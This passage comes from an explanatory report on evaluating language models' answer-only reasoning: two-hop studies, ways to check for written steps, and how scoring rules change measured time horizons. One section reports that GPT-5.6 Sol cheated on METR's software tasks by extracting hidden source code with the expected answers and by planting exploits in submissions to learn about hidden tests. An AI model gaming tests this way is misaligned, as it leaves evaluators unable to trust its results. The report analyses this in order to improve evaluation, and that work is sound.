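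Kim and colleagues also identified attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text, that carry the bridge towards the final answer. Strengthening the output of these heads, without further training, corrected up to 51.7% of the cases where a model had answered a question correctly in English but not in another language. A direct-answer score can therefore be well below what the same network could achieve with a small internal adjustment.

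Some researchers set the answer format by example. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) uses prompts made of input-output pairs, so the model can infer from the pattern that only an output should follow. In one task, which adds 100 to a number and then doubles it, the model has to get from 5 to 210 without writing the bridge, 105. The model picks its most likely token at each step, and the study requires an exact match with the expected output. If the whole reply has to match, written steps are rejected, but so are harmless words around a correct answer. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), which tries to predict from a model's internal features which combinations the model will get wrong, also uses example prompts, with ten examples in each.

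Other researchers train small models that cannot write out their reasoning. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented symbols. Each two-hop query gave the model one entity and two relations, and the target was the final entity. The training data contained every individual fact but only some of the two-hop combinations.

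The model learned to answer new combinations if the second fact had already appeared as the second step of another two-hop example. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, however long the model trained. Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to the upper layers. When a fact was trained on its own, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only had to turn it into an output, so the upper layers never learned to look up that fact from an internal representation of the bridge entity.

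This pattern fits the results with invented people well. In Balesni and colleagues' first experiment, the test facts had never appeared in any two-hop example, which is the condition in which Zhang and colleagues' model fails. In the Scala experiment, only the first fact was new. The second was real, and the model might already have combined it with other facts during its original training. Balesni and colleagues did not explain the difference between their experiments, and a result from a tiny transformer can't establish the cause in a large one, but the match is a good reason to be careful about generalising from newly taught facts.

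Two other studies examine the same gap between the bridge as output and the bridge as input. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified mathematical setting, a model needs training examples that map the bridge to itself before it can answer two-hop questions. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) trains on such examples alongside the separate facts and uses two-hop queries only for the test. Ordinary text may provide this kind of practice when an artificial dataset doesn't.

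Zhang and colleagues also closed the gap by changing the architecture. They made the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four and ran the network twice, so the second run could apply the same layers to a result the first had computed internally. This looped model succeeded on every type of two-hop question. Part of Astra's network is also looped, but an eight-layer model trained on symbols can't show how much Astra gains from it.

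### Choosing a check

The table compares four ways to detect or prevent written steps. An evaluator can combine them.

| Method | What it catches or prevents | What it misses | How it can distort the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for the bridge | Replies that name the intermediate fact | Paraphrases, misspellings and steps that don't name the bridge | Rejects a bare answer that happens to contain the bridge, such as "Mexico City" when the bridge is Mexico |
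| Judge model | Steps in any wording, if its instructions ask for them | Anything its instructions leave out | Borderline text may get different labels from different judges |
| Restricted output tokens | Almost all text except permitted answers | A list of several permitted answers, unless the reply is limited to one | Can turn an open question into a choice among options; forces an answer from a model that would have written something else |
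| Training on direct answers | Unfamiliarity with the format, and much of the stray text | Steps that the trained model still writes | Changes the model, which may learn the test's typical answers or get better at the task |

Neither of the first two checks can see hidden reasoning tokens.

A bridge search works best when the intermediate fact has one distinctive name, which is rare in mathematics problems. In the earlier problem about a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, with a diagonal of 5√5, the width is 5 and the area is 50. A search for the digit 5 would reject the correct answer because 50 contains a 5. A search for 5 as a separate number would miss a solution that never calculated the width, such as 2/5 × 125 = 50, which relies on the area being two fifths of the square of the diagonal. For mathematics, searching for equals signs, operators and extra numbers would catch more written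 working than searching for a particular intermediate result.

A judge model can distinguish direct answers from written reasoning, but only if its prompt asks it to look for reasoning. In their tests on real facts, Balesni and colleagues asked GPT-4o only whether the submission contained the content of the expert answer. A reply that named Lennon as an intermediate step before answering Yoko Ono would pass, so the direct-answer scores depended on the models following an instruction to give a single noun phrase without reasoning. Lei and colleagues, by contrast, used a judge to detect written reasoning for their Explicit Inference Rate. An evaluator who uses judges needs to check both whether the answer is correct and whether the reply contains written reasoning, preferably with separate prompts.

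Restricting tokens is the most reliable way to stop a local model from writing out its steps, and it suits numerical answers well. The evaluator could permit only digits, a minus sign, a slash for fractions and the token that ends the reply. This would have stopped Qwen3-235B from writing a calculation inside its answer box. The restriction distorts guessing less on mathematics problems than on questions about cities, because a list of digits reveals almost nothing about the answer, while a list of permitted cities reveals the possible answers. Limiting the answer's length would also stop the model from writing several numbers in a row.

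However, the restriction makes every response look compliant, which hides what the model would have done without it. A model that was about to begin a sentence has to output a digit instead, and that digit may be a poor guide to what the model can work out. Recording the total probability the model gave to the permitted tokens before the restriction would help. A total of 95% would mean the restriction barely interfered, while 2% would be good reason to suspect a format problem.

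Training on direct answers addresses that problem by giving the model practice in the format. Balesni and colleagues compared three training mixtures for Llama 3 8B: the full mixture, one without the written two-hop solutions, and one with only the separate facts. The accuracy of direct answers to the test questions stayed at chance with all three, so practice in answering directly did not give the model the missing ability. The two mixtures without written solutions also made the model much worse at answering two-hop questions step by step.

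That side effect could mislead an evaluator who trains a model on answers alone and then uses the same copy to measure how much written reasoning helps. The copy may have become worse at written reasoning, which would make the benefit look too small. The evaluator should take the score with reasoning from the original model and label the direct-answer score as the result of extra training. The direct-answer score shows what the model can learn to do without writing, which may be more than it could do at release.

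## How the protocol changes the measured horizon

Some responses will usually break the answer-only rule even after an evaluator has switched off thinking and given a strict instruction. How the evaluator scores these responses can alone change the model's measured horizon several-fold. Two studies that count steps instead of minutes show that the details of a protocol can matter this much.

### Adding numbers without writing

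Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how many simple steps a model can carry out when it doesn't need to plan or recall facts. They gave each model a dictionary that paired 100 common words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. They listed some of the words and asked for the sum of their numbers. If the list is "adult" (84) and "brain" (−45), the answer is 39. Each word is one step, in which the model looks up a number and adds it to the total.

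To get direct answers, the team put examples with bare answers in the prompt and told the models to write nothing outside a pair of answer tags. A reply counted as wrong if it had no tags or no valid whole number between them.

The team then searched for the longest list each model could add up in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. No model that answered directly got past six words, not even Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while R1, the thinking version of the same model, managed more than 100. GPT-5 with thinking on reached 2,176.

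A transformer can in principle add a list of numbers in parallel, so the limit of six doesn't come from its depth, and training could raise it. So the team also tried a more sequential task, in which each word stood for a 2 × 2 matrix and the model had to multiply the matrices. Without written reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices.

The 80% threshold makes these limits look shorter than a 50% horizon would. If a model gets each step right with the same probability p, independently of the others, it completes H steps with probability p^H. The horizon at success rate s is then

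H = ln s / ln p

If accuracy per step is constant, lowering the required success rate from 80% to 50% multiplies the horizon by ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, so six steps would become about 19. Sinha and colleagues use this formula only as a rough guide, because they found that accuracy per step falls as a task goes on.

In another experiment, the models received one word per turn and replied with the running total. Qwen3-32B did best, but its success rate fell below 50% within 15 turns. Each reply was supposed to be only a number, but that number was an intermediate result the model could read on the next turn. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how long a task the model can do without writing down intermediate steps, even though each reply would pass an answer-only check.

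Some Qwen3 models put their working inside the tags, as in "39 + 51 = 90", and Sinha and colleagues scored these replies as errors. Format errors affected about a tenth of the samples overall and were more common for Qwen3-8B. This scoring is harsh because one failure ends the run. By the formula above, a model that never miscalculated but broke the format in 1% of its replies would have a horizon of 69 turns. If it broke the format in 10%, its horizon would be less than seven turns.

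An evaluator may also be able to improve compliance by filling the conversation history with bare answers. When the team asked for step-by-step reasoning but left it out of the history, the models soon stopped reasoning in writing, apparently because they were copying the bare answers in earlier turns. The answers in the history should be correct, because models without a thinking mode made more mistakes when the history contained mistakes.

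### Counting identical letters

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count the identical items in a row such as "a, a, a". They define counting capacity as the length up to which a model gives the exact number more often than not. To find it, they tested increasing lengths and fitted a boundary, with one success rate above a half up to that length and another below a half beyond it. Among the measurements that ended in wrong counts, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

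The instruction was "Return only one integer with no words, punctuation, or explanation." The team didn't restrict the tokens a model could write, and the scoring program took the last whole number in the reply. A model could therefore ignore the instruction, count in writing and still pass.

Of the 45,287 replies, 8.6% broke the format. More than half of these were blank, mostly because the model ran out of tokens, and about a third contained written counting or an explanation. The violations were concentrated beyond each model's boundary, where most answers were wrong anyway, so the lenient scoring probably had little effect on most capacities.

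Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception. A side experiment turned reasoning off and capped output at 128 tokens. In 400 of 460 replies to the standard request, the model wrote out its counting until the cap cut it off. Its measured capacity was between 39 and 65, depending on the answer format, compared with between 320 and 424 under the study's usual cap of 8,192 tokens.

Long replies counted as failures under the tight cap but were accepted under the loose one, which changed the result by a factor of 5 to 11. The lower range shows where the model began to write at length, and the higher range includes replies in which it could count in writing. Its answer-only capacity probably lies between the two.

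Dai and Fan also used token counts to check whether the reasoning setting worked. They ran 90 models with reasoning both on and off, but could confirm a difference for only 77. For eight of the others, the provider applied reasoning regardless of the setting, and the remaining five used no reasoning tokens in either mode.

Turning reasoning on did not change the median capacity among the 77 models, although it used 224 times as many tokens in the median case. Dai and Fan's explanation is that a written note helps only if the model can tie it to a place in the input, and a row of identical letters has no distinct places. On the sums, by contrast, written reasoning raised DeepSeek's limit from under four steps to more than 100. The same rate of non-compliance could therefore greatly inflate one test's result and barely affect another's. Neither study timed people on its tasks, so these limits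 can't be converted into minutes.

### One set of responses, several horizons

The scoring rule affects a model's measured horizon in minutes. Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses to tasks that take a skilled person two minutes. Of these, 400 contain only an answer, and 160 of those are correct. The other 600 contain reasoning, and 540 of those are correct.

The evaluator can accept every response, discard the non-compliant ones or count them as failures. To convert each success rate p into a horizon, the curve from the first section can be rearranged as

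h = t × 2^(L/b), where L = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here t is two minutes, b is the slope and L is the log-odds of success. At 70%, the odds are 7 to 3 and L is 0.85. With a slope of 1, the horizon is 2 × 2^0.85, or 3.6 minutes. The table also gives the results for a slope of 0.5, and its last row shows the highest answer-only score consistent with the data.

| Treatment of the 600 non-compliant responses | Success rate | Horizon if b = 1 | Horizon if b = 0.5 |
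|---|---|---|---|
| Accept them | 700 / 1,000 = 70% | 3.6 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Discard them | 160 / 400 = 40% | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Count them as failures | 160 / 1,000 = 16% | 38 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Assume all would have been correct without reasoning | 760 / 1,000 = 76% | 4.4 minutes | 9.9 minutes |

With a slope of 1, the first three rules give horizons that differ by a factor of almost six. With a shallower slope of 0.5, the factor is about 32.

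Accepting every response measures what the model can do with thinking off when it is free to write out its reasoning. Discarding the responses that contain written reasoning assumes that, if the model had answered those 600 tasks directly, it would have done as well on them as on the rest. Counting those responses as failures mixes ability with instruction-following, so a capable model that often ignores the instruction to answer directly gets a low score.

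The true answer-only success rate is unknown because the model never gave direct answers to those 600 tasks. It could be anywhere from 16%, if the model would have failed them all, to 76%, if it would have solved them all. At a slope of 1, the horizon could therefore be anywhere from 38 seconds to 4.4 minutes.

The range narrows a little if we assume that written reasoning never turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The model would then also have failed without it on the 60 tasks that it got wrong with reasoning, so the upper limit falls to 70%. The assumption is reasonable for mathematics, though it won't hold for every problem.

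Better compliance helps much more, because the gap between the two limits always equals the share of non-compliant responses. If 950 of the 1,000 responses were answer-only and 40% of those were correct, the true rate would be between 38% and 43%. The horizon would be between 1.4 and 1.6 minutes, so the scoring rule would hardly matter.

These calculations assume that the evaluator catches every violation. Suppose the checker misses 100 of the 600 responses with reasoning, and 90 of those are correct. The evaluator then scores these 100 as valid answers under either rule. Discarding the other 500 gives 250 correct out of 500, and the horizon rises from 1.5 to 2 minutes. Counting the other 500 as failures gives a success rate of 25% instead of 16%, and the horizon rises from 38 to 56 seconds.

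### When violations cluster on hard problems

Discarding violations gives a fair estimate only if the remaining tasks resemble the discarded ones. This is unlikely on a mixed test, as Lei and colleagues' contrasting results for sociology and abstract algebra showed.

Suppose the 1,000 two-minute tasks consist of 500 recall questions and 500 calculations. The model answers 350 of the recall questions directly and gets 154 right, or 44%. It answers only 50 of the calculations directly and gets 6 right, or 12%. Together these make up the 160 correct answers out of 400.

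The model's answer-only success rate over all 1,000 tasks would be 28%, halfway between 44% and 12%, if the same rates applied to the questions on which it wrote out reasoning. Discarding those questions gives 40%, because nearly nine in ten of the remaining questions test recall. At a slope of 1, the horizon is 62 seconds with the correction and 91 seconds without it.

This correction is uncertain because it relies on only 50 calculations. The model may also have answered those 50 directly because they were unusually easy, in which case 28% is still too high.

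The distortion can be worse when the tasks differ in length. Suppose each length includes some problems that the model can solve at sight and others that it needs to work out. The model answers the first kind directly and gets 80% right. It always writes out its reasoning for the second kind, and would get 10% right without that reasoning.

| Human time | Share solvable at sight | True answer-only success | Success after discarding |
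|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 80% | 66% | 80% |
| 4 minutes | 50% | 45% | 80% |
| 16 minutes | 20% | 24% | 80% |

The true horizon is a little under three minutes. After non-compliant answers are discarded, the model appears to solve 80% of tasks at every length, so the curve is flat and never reaches 50%. An evaluator who saw only the last column might conclude that the horizon was far beyond 16 minutes. Publishing the compliance rate for each task length would reveal the problem, because the rate would fall from 80% to 20% as tasks get longer.

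### Asking again

An evaluator can also repeat a question until the model responds with only an answer. This keeps hard questions in the test and replaces some unknown results with observed ones.

In the two-minute example, suppose each new attempt at one of the 600 questions has a 30% chance of being answer-only. After four more attempts, about 450 of the questions would have an answer-only response. If 90 of those were correct, the model would have 250 correct answers to 850 questions, with 150 questions unresolved. The success rate would be between 25% and 40%, depending on those 150, and at a slope of 1 the horizon would be between 56 seconds and 1.5 minutes. The retries would reduce the ratio of the longest possible horizon to the shortest from 7 to 1.6.

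The model may never give a compliant response to some questions, so the evaluator needs a rule for them. These are probably the questions where the model is most likely to write out its reasoning, so discarding them would bring back the earlier bias on a smaller scale. Retries can also favour lucky attempts at a single question, because the model may give a bare answer only when it happens to produce the number easily. Those attempts may be correct more often than its other direct answers would have been.

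The evaluator should repeat a question only if the response broke the rule against written reasoning, not if the answer was wrong. A model that is right on 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of at least one correct answer in five, so keeping the best of five would overstate how often it is right on a single attempt.

The conditions should also stay the same across attempts. If the evaluator makes the instruction firmer after each violation, the hardest questions will get the firmest wording. Similarly, Dai and Fan kept their output cap fixed because raising it on a retry would have tied a model's token allowance to the length of the sequence.

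Retries may achieve little if the model always picks its most likely next token, since it may give the same answer again. But commercial models' outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. In five repeat scans at that setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6's counting capacity ranged from 370 to 424.

### From accuracy to minutes

Researchers often report how much a protocol changes accuracy without measuring a time horizon. The curve gives a rough way to convert one into the other. For a task of length t, the log-odds of success are

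L(t) = b(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Suppose a change of protocol adds the same amount d to the log-odds at every task length. The new log-odds are

b(log₂ h − log₂ t) + d = b(log₂ h + d/b − log₂ t)

This is the same curve with log₂ h + d/b in place of log₂ h, so the new horizon is h × 2^(d/b). The multiplier does not depend on task length, so it is the same for a horizon of one minute as for a horizon of one hour.

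The largest effect in the earlier experiments came when Lei and colleagues prefilled the start of the answer, and average accuracy on open-ended mathematics fell from 83.78% to 32.76%. The log-odds are 1.64 at the first figure and −0.72 at the second, so d is −2.36. With a slope of 1, the horizon would shrink by a factor of 2^2.36, or about 5. With a slope of 0.5, the factor would be 2^4.72, or about 26. With a slope of 0.6, as estimated earlier from METR's software results, it would be about 15.

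The strict instruction had a smaller effect than prefilling. Average accuracy under the instruction was 71.60%, a drop of 0.72 in log-odds, which would shorten the horizon by a factor of only 1.6 at a slope of 1. An evaluator could reasonably call either method answer-only testing, but the horizon under the instruction would be about three times as long as under prefilling at a slope of 1, and almost ten times as long at a slope of 0.5. Much of this difference arises because the models often kept writing out their working despite the instruction.

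These multipliers are calculated, not measured, and the calculation assumes that prefilling lowers the log-odds of success equally at every task length. Prefilling probably lowers them more on longer tasks, which tend to need more working. The curve would then be steeper, and a single multiplier couldn't describe the change in the horizon.

The slope is also a guess, since nobody timed people on these problems. The accuracy figures are averages over four models and two benchmarks, and averaging understates the shift in log-odds. Suppose a model solves 95% of one half of a test and 50% of the other, for an average of 72.5%. If its log-odds of success fell by 2 on both halves, it would solve 72% and 12%, for an average of 42%. The log-odds of the average would fall by only 1.3, so the true multiplier could be larger than the calculated one.

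The multipliers reflect format problems, such as DeepSeek's unusable answer boxes, as well as the loss of written reasoning.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

In June 2026, a scoring rule changed a published time horizon by more than a factor of ten. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual software tasks, in which models can use tools and write at any length. METR forbade cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task rules out. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

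A run in which the model cheats is like an answer-only response that contains reasoning. In both cases, the model may get the right result by a forbidden method, and nobody knows whether it would have succeeded without that method. METR calculated the horizon under all three rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
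| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates fall in the same order as in the worked example, and the longest is at least 24 times the shortest. Discarding removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. This helps explain why the upper end of the interval for the discarding estimate is almost 900 times the lower end.

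METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

The rule also affects how Sol ranks. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, so Sol is behind it under the first rule and far ahead under the third. Horizons this long are unreliable whichever rule is used. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before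 it*.

An answer-only test should be easier to score, because written reasoning is usually easier to recognise than a clever exploit. But it has the same shortage of data if models write out their reasoning on nearly all the long tasks. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, just as it affects how often a model gives a bare answer.

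### Trends between model generations

A chart of horizons over time can be misleading even if every model gets the same tasks and scoring rule, because newer models may follow the instruction to answer without written reasoning more or less often than older ones.

Suppose an older model always answers without written reasoning and solves 40% of two-minute tasks. A newer model has the same answer-only ability, but it writes out its reasoning on a random half of the tasks and gets 90% of those right. At a slope of 1, the older model's horizon is 1.5 minutes. If the evaluator accepts every response, the newer model scores 65% and its horizon appears to double to 3.1 minutes. If the evaluator counts responses with written reasoning as failures, the newer model scores 20% and its horizon appears to halve to 46 seconds. Discarding those responses would correctly show no change, but only because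 they occur at random in this example.

The same rules can hide real progress. If the newer model's answer-only success rate had risen to 60%, its true horizon would be 2.6 minutes. With half its responses counted as failures, it would score 30%, and its horizon would seem to have fallen from 1.5 minutes to 1.1.

Sol is a real example of the same difficulty. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software for running agents. Sol's measured horizon, the newest point on the chart, therefore depends more on how cheating is scored than the horizons of earlier models do.

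Changes in the available controls can have a similar effect. An evaluator might prefill answers for an older model but have to rely on an instruction for a newer one because its provider doesn't allow prefilling. By the earlier calculation, that switch alone could triple the measured horizon at a slope of 1. METR found in 2025 that the horizon of models using tools doubled every seven months. At that rate, a threefold rise would represent almost a year of progress.

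In the counting study, Claude Opus 4.6 had a capacity of 618 with reasoning off, but Opus 4.7 had only 158. Compliance and settings also changed between the two models. Opus 4.6 broke the single-number format in 35% of its replies across its two configurations, so some of its correct answers may have depended on written counting. Anthropic's models reject or ignore the temperature setting from Opus 4.7 onwards, so the two scores come from different sampling conditions.

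Neither difference is likely to explain a fourfold drop. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 580 with reasoning off, even though only 5% of its replies broke the format. When Dai and Fan repeated the scan around the boundary for nine models without temperature control, the standard deviation was at most 6% of each model's capacity. A change in the model or in how Anthropic serves it is a more likely cause. An evaluator could not have ruled out the simpler explanations without the compliance records and the repeated scans.

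The study's yearly figures also depend on which measurements it includes. The median capacity was 35 for models released in 2023, 27 for 2024, 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026, a 1.6-fold rise from 2023, which had only four models, or a twofold rise from 2024. The medians leave out scans that ended because a model ran out of tokens, and they count reasoning-on and reasoning-off versions separately. A larger share of reasoning versions in later years may not matter much for counting, where reasoning made no difference to the median, but it could have produced a steep rise by itself on the sums in Sinha and colleagues' study.

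The best way to avoid mistaking a protocol change for progress is to rerun some older models whenever the protocol changes. If an older model's horizon triples under the new protocol, a newer model's threefold lead over the older model's original result is no evidence of progress. Evaluators could also compare models only on the problems that all of them answered without written reasoning, like the shared question sets in two-hop studies, though such a set would probably over-represent problems that need little working.
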